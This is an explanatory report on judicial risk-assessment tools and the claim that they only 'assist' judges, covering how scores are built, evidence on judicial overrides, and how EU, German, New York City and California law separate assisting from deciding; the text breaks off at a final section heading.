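# Judges, risk scores and the claim that an AI system only assists

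## What the assistive label claims and how to test it

A bail hearing is a court appearance, usually within a day or two of an arrest, at which a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return (release on recognizance), attach conditions such as weekly phone calls or an electronic monitor, require payment before release (money bail), or, where the law allows it, order detention. Money bail that a defendant cannot pay also amounts to detention, as Lovins and Magnuson (2026) note in their Oregon study, *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*. In many American courts, the judge now has a risk score when making this decision, a number or category that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.

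Judges also see risk scores at sentencing, when they choose a punishment after a conviction. The scores appear in the background reports that courts order before sentencing. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published a collection of these reports in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, and argued that the software behind the scores was biased against Black defendants.

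Most pretrial tools predict missed court dates and new arrests. Arrests are a rough measure of crime, since many crimes go unreported and arrests rise and fall with police resources. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore place more confidence in studies of missed court dates.

Officials and developers usually present the scores as help for the judge. The Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a leaflet about one widely used tool, states that "the final decision will always be made by a judge." The assistive label is this claim that a system only supports a decision because a person makes the final choice. Agencies apply the same label to software that screens calls about child abuse or checks claims for benefits. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*,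 Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents that call for a person's involvement when governments use algorithms, and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which few policymakers had examined. Courts are a good place to test this assumption because whether a defendant came back is much easier to judge than, say, whether a damages award was the right size.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

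The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example of how a risk score works because its rules are short and public. Its developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the developers appear to have used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, to estimate how strongly each fact about a defendant is associated with each outcome, and then rounded the results to whole numbers.

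Court staff look up nine facts in existing records: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, gives the points for each. Take an invented defendant, aged 21, whose current charge is not violent:

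| Fact | Points toward a missed court date | Points toward a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not counted | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier conviction, a misdemeanour | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | not counted |
| No earlier sentence to jail or prison | not counted | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score on the scale from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

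A separate calculation concerns arrests for violent offences and produces only a yes-or-no flag. The flag appears at four points, and this defendant has two.

Lovins and Magnuson compared risk scores with outcomes in 7,077 closed cases in Multnomah County. In the group rated least likely to miss court, 14.5% of people missed a hearing and had a warrant issued, compared with 43.2% in the group rated most likely. People with higher scores missed court more often, but most people with the highest score still came. Given one randomly chosen person who missed court and one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the person who missed court about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most tools in the field fall between 60% and 70%. The score describes a group of people with similar records, so it cannot establish whether a particular defendant will miss court.

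The same initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that the PSA on its own neither directs a judge to release or detain anyone nor recommends any condition, so a 4 or a 5 is not advice either. Local officials supply the advice through a matrix, a policy table that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff usually write it together. In *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, the invented defendant is assigned Level 2. Multnomah County has its own table and levels, and its Level 2 means a phone call to the sheriff's office every other week. Arizona Courts recommend maximum conditions for certain charges, or when the violence flag is present, before staff consult the matrix.

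So a recommendation is a policy for responding to a score, which is an estimate. Under the terms in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), courts may not change the nine facts or their points, but they decide what each score should trigger. In the Calaveras table, people with a missed-court score of 4 have a 73% chance of appearing. No statistical method can determine how much supervision a 27% chance of missing court justifies.

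The policy part has also changed, as the initiative explains in *Responsible Use of the PSA*, a notice to early adopters. The first courts to adopt the PSA used a framework that matched scores and charges to a recommended decision. Since 2018 the tool's owners have moved courts to a matrix that applies only after a judge has chosen release, and they now advise against mentioning detention or money bail in it. Findings about "the PSA" from different courts may therefore concern quite different advice.

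The difference between a score and a recommendation matters when counting overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation. Judges in Multnomah County do not use the scores to choose between jail and release, so a researcher who counted every jailed defendant with a low score as an override would be wrong to assume that the judge had been advised to release them. A judge can also accept a score but reject the recommendation, thinking that a one-in-four chance of a missed hearing is a poor reason for fortnightly phone calls.

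### Three claims inside one label

"The judge decides" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least three, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Calling a tool assistive can imply three claims. The first is that the judge has the authority to reject the tool's output. Statutes, court rules and job descriptions settle whether this is true, and legal definitions of assisting a decision mostly cover only this claim. The second is that the judge actually exercises separate judgement when the score is in view, which only evidence about behaviour can show. The third is that this judgement reduces the harm the tool would otherwise do. Testing that requires evidence about errors and who bears them.

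A judge with full power to disagree with a risk score may still sign whatever comes up, and even one who thinks hard about every file may do worse than the points table. Green objects that policymakers give people authority over a tool and then claim good results from their oversight, which lets agencies adopt faulty tools with an easy conscience. In Green's reading of the research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight that these policies require.

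Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing four years later about criminal courts, find no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores. They find that scores have at most modest effects on decisions and that judges often override them. The two positions are closer than they look, because judges who mostly ignore a score are exercising separate judgement but not necessarily catching the tool's mistakes. Green grants that public decisions should respond to a person's particular circumstances, which a fixed formula cannot do. That is a reason to keep a judge in charge regardless of error rates. But the assistive label usually also implies less harm, which is the part of the claim that evidence can test.

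Three patterns of behaviour could break the link between authority and results. The best known is automation bias, which means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a child-welfare hotline, separates two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a judge sees a low score and passes over a threat to a witness described in the police report. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a judge imposes strict conditions because of a high score based on a missed hearing, although a letter in the file says the record of it was a clerical mistake. (The courtroom examples are invented.) Both errors require that contrary evidence was available, so the term automation bias does not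 cover a judge who follows a wrong score when nothing in the case points the other way.

The opposite tendency is reluctance to use a tool, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even when they know that it predicts better than they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that the evidence for automation bias comes largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a correct answer to find, whereas the evidence for aversion comes mostly from forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster makes mistakes. Bail decisions rely on forecasts of this second kind, so findings about pilots should be applied to judges with caution.

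Selective adherence is harder to spot than either. It means following a tool more readily when its output fits one's prior beliefs or concerns certain groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts advice to release 90% of the time for one group of defendants and 60% of the time for another group of equal size. The judge's overall rate is 75%, so the judge looks like someone who takes the tool seriously but thinks independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues call such patterns differential compliance. They cite earlier research that links these patterns to wider gaps between Black and white defendants, and between poor and rich ones, after courts introduced risk scores. Selective adherence could therefore lead to unequal decisions even if the tool's error rates were the same for every group.

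We can't infer any of these from a judge's attitude to the tool. A hotline worker, for example, may trust a score as an estimate of risk but decide on other grounds, such as a colleague's investigation of the same family last month.

### Agreement, influence and error correction

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: how well the tool predicts, how it compares with a person who has no tool, and what happens when a person decides with the tool's help. Answering one doesn't answer the others. The two authors compare the sequence to drug development, in which a compound must pass basic safety tests, then do well against current practice, and then show its worth in large trials. The assistive label is a claim about the last stage, so a validation study like the one in Multnomah County, which belongs to the first, can't show whether the label is accurate.

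Their framework also explains why a judge might help or hurt. The tool uses only recorded facts, while the judge also has case-specific facts that no database holds, such as a defendant's expression of remorse. But the judge is also influenced by noise, such as demeanour, tiredness and whatever happens to stand out that morning. An override may correct a mistake if it is based on an unrecorded fact or create one if it is based on noise, and an outside observer can't tell which has happened.

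The easiest statistic for courts to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation. It is a poor guide to the tool's influence, which is the change in decisions that its output causes. The following figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that would match the tool if judges never saw it | 850 | 500 |
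| Decisions that match once judges see it | 860 | 650 |
| Net change | 10 | 150 |

The tool hardly changed how often decisions matched it in court A, where judges already weighed the same criminal records in much the same way. In court B it changed at least 150 decisions in every 1,000, although judges there still depart from it in 350. Someone who saw only the middle row would wrongly conclude that judges in court A defer to the tool and judges in court B think for themselves. The net change is only the minimum number of decisions the tool changed, because ten extra matches could come from 60 decisions that moved toward the tool and 50 that moved away.

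Nobody can observe the first row directly. In the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, Google DeepMind researcher D'Amour (2025) points out that software can be run again on last year's files, but a person who has decided a case with the tool's help cannot decide it afresh without it. Researchers have to find a comparison group instead. They can compare the same court before and after it adopted the tool or, better, randomly assign which cases come with a score, as a team did in Dane County, Wisconsin.

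Measuring influence does not show whether the decisions improved. That depends on whether the judge corrects errors, overriding the tool when it is wrong and following it when it is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool gives wrong advice in 200 of 1,000 cases, and that each case is a choice between two options, so rejecting right advice always produces a wrong decision. A judge overrides 30% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. The judge corrects 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations, leaving 140 errors, but also rejects 240 of the 800 right ones, which brings the total to 380 errors. That is nearly twice the 200 errors that would have resulted from following the tool every time, even though the judge overrode it 300 times and could describe any of the 60 corrections in good faith.

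If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the judge overrides a share *a* of its wrong advice and a share *b* of its right advice, the share of cases decided wrongly is *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*. That is lower than *e* only when *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, a threshold that rises as the tool becomes more accurate. With a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time, the judge must reject wrong advice more than four times as readily as right advice to do better than following it blindly. With a tool that is wrong a tenth of the time, the judge must do so more than nine times as readily.

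The sum treats all errors as equal, though few people would rate a needless month in jail the same as a missed hearing. It also compares the judge using the score with the tool alone. If the same judge would have made 420 errors without any score, then 380 is an improvement, and whether to call the tool a success depends on which comparison is used.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Both examples assumed that someone knows when the tool was wrong. In a real court, that is often impossible to know. When a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether the defendant came back, but when the judge orders detention, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

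D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Bail decisions have the same problem. A lenient override leaves evidence, sometimes including news coverage, while a harsh override of good advice leaves none, so a judge trying to learn from experience would learn mainly about mistakes of leniency.

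Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that we can't safely assume detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because judges may have detained them for something the score leaves out. Imagine 100 defendants with identical scores. A judge releases 80, and 20 of those miss court, a rate of 25%. If the 20 detained defendants were no different, five of them would have missed court as well. But depending on why the judge detained them, anywhere from none to all 20 might have missed court. The rate for all 100 defendants could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

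Better study designs can work around the fact that nobody observes how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, which shows how such people behave. An experiment that randomly decides which of the judges' cases come with a score goes further. The proportion of defendants who would miss court if everyone were released is unknown, but randomization makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The difference depends only on how many people judges detained in each group and how many released people missed court, both of which the court can count. D'Amour's commentary sets out this result and its limit. Researchers can learn whether judges do better with the tool than without it, but they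 can calculate only a range for the tool acting alone, because its recommendations would free some people whom judges in fact detained.

Even with perfect records of behaviour, a judge's decision is hard to test as a prediction because it may rest on other aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A judge may give someone with a low risk score a long sentence to punish the crime, while agreeing that the person will never offend again, so the decision shouldn't be counted as a failed forecast. Bail is a cleaner test because the law in some jurisdictions lets judges consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, so a wrong decision there is more plausibly a wrong prediction.

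## How laws separate assisting from deciding

Whether a system only assists a decision can have legal consequences. A New York City employer must obtain a bias audit if its hiring software "substantially" assists a decision, but not if the software helps only a little. A German credit agency argued that a rule on automated decisions did not apply to it because banks made the loan decisions. In Wisconsin, whether a prison sentence was lawful depended partly on how much weight the judge had given a risk score. Each law draws the line between assisting and deciding in a different place, and enforcing each one requires different evidence.

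### A score the judge may consider

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, alleging that he drove the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten on three scales. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison, or for how long. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

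Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had denied him due process because the company kept its formula secret, the score described a group rather than him, and it took account of his gender. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the state's supreme court, rejected all three arguments. Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighted his record, but he could check the report's 21 answers about it. The court believed that including gender made the score more accurate.

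Bradley answered the complaint about group data by relying on the judge's discretion. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool misses. Bradley expected sentencing judges to use discretion in the same way, but cited no data on how often they did.

The court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. It barred them from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from making it the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

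A judge probably could not keep these uses apart. If the only options are probation and prison, a judge who concludes that supervision in the community would be unsafe has also chosen prison.

The court also required every background report that contains a COMPAS score to include written warnings for the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some researchers have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Other warnings state that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and that it was meant to help the corrections department, not sentencing judges. The court wanted officials to update the warnings as research progressed.

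The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that any of this would change much. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, he said that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. The warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to work out how much to discount a score of eight.

Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack worried that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and said that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the supreme court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe,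 the company that made it.

Roggensack's distinction is clear by definition but hard to apply to an actual sentencing decision. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Bradley accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. But a single case can't confirm how much the score influenced the judge.

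The rule about independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, so a judge swayed by a high score can nearly always cite the long record that produced it. An appeal court would then find proper reasons in the transcript whether or not the score had changed the sentence. The court would need a comparison group to tell the difference, and an appeal doesn't provide one.

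### The purpose a provider declares

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. The provider (the company or public body that supplies the system), rather than the judge, defines that purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Some purposes make a system high-risk. High-risk systems are not banned, but they must be accurate, have their risks controlled and allow for human oversight.

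Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act makes a system high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how officials should read the list.

Two entries in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, could cover a court's risk score. Point 8(a) concerns systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a case. Point 6(d) concerns systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Point 6(d) is the closer fit, even though the user is a judge, because the European Commission treats criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities, and its examples under that point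 include a system that estimates reoffending for criminal courts. Under either entry, calling a system assistive does not exempt it, and point 8(a) uses the word "assist" to define the systems it classes as high-risk.

A score for missed court dates is harder to classify, since missing a hearing is not necessarily an offence. It might come under point 6(d), which also mentions assessing a person's past criminal behaviour, or under point 8(a) if the score helps a judge interpret the facts of a case, but the Commission's examples don't make clear whether either point applies.

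A person's involvement does make a legal difference under Article 5 of the Act, which bans systems that predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Commission's draft places a tool outside the ban if it supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, as when there is reasonable suspicion against a defendant. Human judgement can therefore help move a system from the banned category to the high-risk one, but it cannot take a system out of the high-risk category.

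### Four exemptions, and why a risk score gets none

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that plays only a minor part in decisions. The system must meet at least one of four grounds. The following examples come from the Commission's draft.

| The system's task | An example that qualifies | What would forfeit the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Extracting the names and roles of the parties from a claim so that clerks can send summonses | Rating or ranking material by its value to the decision |
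| Improving finished human work | Proofreading a judgment without changing its content | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed checks of benefit claims with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Collecting and pre-sorting convictions and probation reports for a case file | Recommending what to do in the case |

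These exemptions share the idea that the system does not "materially influence" the decision. One of the Act's explanatory paragraphs defines such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure that impact, though it sounds measurable. According to the Commission, a provider must show that the system fits one of the four grounds, read narrowly, and there is no separate assessment of whether it poses a risk. So it seems a provider couldn't exempt a risk score by producing a study in which judges ignored it.

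The Commission also holds that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system belongs on the list. Human involvement can matter for the exemptions, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. A provider therefore can't lower a system's class just by requiring someone to approve its output.

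A case-specific recommendation does not count as preparation either. A system that shows an official the relevant statute and internal guidelines may be preparatory, because it supplies general information. A system that evaluates a particular case or makes a recommendation about it plays what the Commission calls a decisive role. This classification depends on the kind of output rather than on how people respond to it, so a recommendation that judges reject half the time is still decisive in this sense.

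Whether a risk score only prepares for a decision hardly matters, because a system that profiles people can never use the exemptions. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour. Using a defendant's record to estimate the chance of a new arrest is therefore profiling. Sorting people by age alone, with no prediction or judgement, is not necessarily profiling.

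One of the Commission's examples is close to the usual description of an American pretrial tool. Police use a system to calculate a reoffending score for a detained young suspect. The system is high-risk even though officials consider the score alongside other information and the competent authorities make the final decision.

In another example, a system helps judges who handle many similar claims. It extracts the facts of each claim, groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The fact extraction alone might qualify for an exemption. But the Commission assesses the parts together when their joint output may materially influence a decision, so a provider can't gain the exemption by selling them separately. By contrast, software that only transcribes hearings is outside point 8(a), even though a mistake in the transcript could harm someone. Its status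 could change if it also picked out the key arguments for the judge.

### Ways around the provider's description

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by prohibiting court use in its terms of service. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission considers such a prohibition insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote court use. A regulator can check this by reading the documents before any defendant receives a score. This makes the test much more practical than Wisconsin's rule, which requires someone to work out what a judge was thinking.

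A more promising argument is that the tool isn't an AI system. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. A clerk can work out a PSA score on paper, so a provider could plausibly argue that the points table infers nothing, even though its developers used statistics to derive it. The argument gets weaker as the software gets more complex. A defendant has no obvious reason to care about the difference, since a high score from a simple table can lead to the same conditions as one from a neural network.

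Providers also make the first assessment of their own systems. If they claim an exemption, the draft requires them to document their reasons, including why the system does not profile anyone, and to register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise compliance, can then ask for the assessment, overrule it and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The database gives regulators a list of exempted systems to inspect, but it won't reveal providers that decided their products were never on the Annex III list.

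Uses that the provider did not intend are harder to regulate. The maker of a general chatbot may consistently exclude court work, but a judge could still paste in a case file and ask which side has the better argument. A regulator who relied on the provider's documents would then draw the wrong conclusion about how the judge reached the decision. A court that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's duties, but a judge who does this privately may leave no evidence for an inspector to find.

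The details may still change, since the European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for comment. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance firm Secure Privacy, in its article *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and expects a final version by the end of the year.

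The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. The Commission's draft gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to deal with high-risk systems that were already in use before the rules took effect.

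### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law looks at what the recipient of a score does with it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a person intervene and to contest the result. The word "solely" appears to let a company avoid the rule simply by putting an employee between the computer and the customer.

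The Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells these scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and a general explanation but withheld the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

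The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, the customer would have no right to an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and could demand one only from the bank, which didn't.

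This test is harder to avoid by wording a brochure carefully, because it depends on how people behave. But it needs much better evidence. A regulator would want to know how many low-scoring applicants each lender refused, and even that would only show how often the lender's decisions agreed with the scores. The lender might have refused most of those applicants anyway because of their incomes. The ruling does not set a percentage at which a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score, or explain whether such independent reasons matter.

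A scoring company could exploit this uncertainty by asking the lenders it serves to record a second reason for every refusal. Their files would then resemble the sentencing transcript in Loomis's case. A regulator could respond by comparing applicants who had similar incomes and debts but different scores, if the lenders had kept the data.

A separate directive, not the GDPR, governs criminal courts' work on prosecutions and sentences. It has its own restriction on solely automated decisions, so lawyers could only extend the SCHUFA reasoning to a bail score by analogy. A risk score that judges mostly ignore would fail a SCHUFA-style test of actual use but remain high-risk under the AI Act. The judge's private chatbot would pass that test if the judge followed its advice, but it would not be high-risk, because this use falls outside its provider's declared purpose.

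### New York City's employers classify themselves

Neither of the main American rules that depend on this distinction applies to judges, but under New York City's, the user of a tool decides whether the law covers it. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

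The city's consumer protection department defined the phrase narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. It therefore doesn't apply to an employer that weighs a score equally with several other criteria.

An input's official weight can be a poor guide to its influence on a decision. Suppose an employer rates applicants on three ten-point scales, with a software score counting for 30% of the total and each of two interviews for 35%.

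| | Software score (30%) | First interview (35%) | Second interview (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

Both interviewers preferred candidate B, but candidate A won once the software's score was added. Interviewers often give similar marks to everyone, so a software score that varies more can determine the ranking even though it has less weight. A regulator might argue that the software had overruled the interviewers. The employer could reply that nobody had reached a conclusion until the numbers were added up, and that the software's score had the least weight of the three. To settle this, the regulator would need the individual marks as well as the formula.

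In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't assist substantially enough. An outsider can't distinguish either group from employers that ignored their duties. The title refers to this problem. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected people from the less favoured group at more than four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. Employers with worse results may have had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them, but the study could not test this.

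New York City has done little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A public register of exempted tools, like the EU's, would at least show which employers had considered whether their tools were exempt and what they had concluded.

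### California's test of the reviewer

Rules from California's privacy agency that came into force in January 2026 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about it, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

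An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency removed that part. In the adopted version, a business substantially replaces human decision-making only when it uses a tool's output without human involvement, so the rules don't cover a tool that merely assists.

The agency did, however, define what a person must do to count as involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This excludes an employee who approves whatever appears on the screen. An employee who reads every file carefully but always follows the tool can still qualify, even if the tool is often wrong, because the definition does not require the reviewer's judgement to reduce errors.

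A business could try to satisfy a human review requirement with a training certificate and a box marked "reviewed". To check whether the review was real, a regulator would need records of what the reviewer opened and how long each review took. An employee who approves 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so a claim of careful analysis would be hard to believe. Slow reviews would be less conclusive, because an employee can spend ten minutes on a file without questioning the score.

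California's Civil Rights Council has separate employment rules, in force since October 2025. They define an automated-decision system as one that makes a decision about a job or "facilitates" a human's decision about one, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. A recruiter in Los Angeles who carefully reviews every software score may therefore be outside the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, but the employment rules still cover the software.

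## How often judges depart from risk scores and why

When a legal test depends on how people use a score, applying it requires evidence of what those people decide. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) compared judges' decisions with a tool's recommendations in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. An arraignment is the hearing at which a court first deals with a charge. In felony cases, the judges were often stricter than the tool recommended.

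### New York's tool usually recommends release

The city's tool estimates how likely a defendant is to attend every court date. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency interview people in the courthouse cells, check their criminal records and calculate a score from 0 to 25. A higher score is better for the defendant, unlike with the PSA. The judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer all receive the score and one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or do not release on recognizance. The third is not a recommendation to jail the defendant, since it still allows release under supervision.

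The behavioural design organisation ideas42 (2021), which worked on the project, described applying behavioural research to get judges to adopt the new assessment tool.

The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants and advised against it for 9%, but judges granted it to 63%. The gap between recommendations and decisions depended heavily on the charge.

| | Violent felony | Nonviolent felony | Misdemeanour |
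|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognizance | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judges granted it, all cases | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Judges agreed when the tool recommended it | 30% | 51% | 83% |
| Judges agreed when the tool advised against it | 96% | 89% | 75% |

Nobody can measure whether judges follow the recommendation "consider all options", since any decision satisfies it. Of all the violent felony defendants whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance, judges instead ordered supervised release for 29% and bail or detention without bail for 41%.

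In violent felony cases, judges withheld release on recognizance 96% of the time when the tool did not recommend it (the bottom row) and 70% of the time when it did. The 96% does not by itself show deference, since judges usually withheld release on recognizance even when the tool recommended it. Decisions did vary with the tool's advice, by 26 percentage points, but judges also see the criminal records behind the score, which may explain some of the difference.

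Judges were also less likely to follow the tool's recommendation for release when a person's score was lower. In violent felony cases, they granted release on recognizance to 39% of people with a perfect score (25), 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. An earlier validation of the tool found that 96% of released people with a perfect score attended every court date.

### Guns, records and race

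Among violent charges, judges followed a recommendation to release in 48% of assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases.

New York law makes these departures hard to classify as mistakes. Judges are supposed to choose the conditions needed to bring a defendant back to court, and are not allowed to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. But the law also lists factors they must consider, and in 2022 it was amended so that these include, in every case, any history of using or possessing firearms and any allegation of serious harm. A judge who sets bail in a gun case may be following that list while accepting that the defendant will probably return. The tool already allows for some of judges' caution by requiring a higher score to recommend release for a violent felony than for a misdemeanour. Goh and colleagues point out that people charged with violent felonies are,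 if anything, more likely to come back.

Criminal history and housing also predicted departures. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release when a defendant had earlier warrants, earlier convictions or another pending case. They were roughly half as likely to follow it for people with no current address as for people who had spent at least three years at their last two addresses. The score already counts these facts, so Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give them too much weight.

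That conclusion is plausible but a little too strong. The statistical model includes criminal history and housing but apparently not the score itself. Someone with old warrants may score 20 while someone without them scores 25, so a judge who treats them differently might be paying close attention to the score. But a difference in scores can't explain why judges so often refused release to people with a perfect 25.

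Judges' decisions differed more by race than the tool's recommendations did. Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release on recognizance for 78% of Black defendants, 78% of Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed those recommendations for 26%, 32% and 43% respectively. They set bail for 44% of the Black defendants recommended for release, compared with 29% of the white defendants.

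Goh and colleagues found that Black defendants were 17 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get the recommended release. Adjusting for charges, criminal history and other recorded differences reduced the gap to 9 points. The remaining gap could reflect bias, or details missing from the data, which recorded only broad categories of charge. One category covered robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping.

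This pattern fits selective adherence, but it would also appear if judges never opened the assessment and treated Black defendants more harshly. Goh and colleagues had no record of whether judges considered the tool, and they warn that both agreement and disagreement with it could be coincidental. Court records cannot show what the same judges would have done without the tool.

### Following the tool or being lenient

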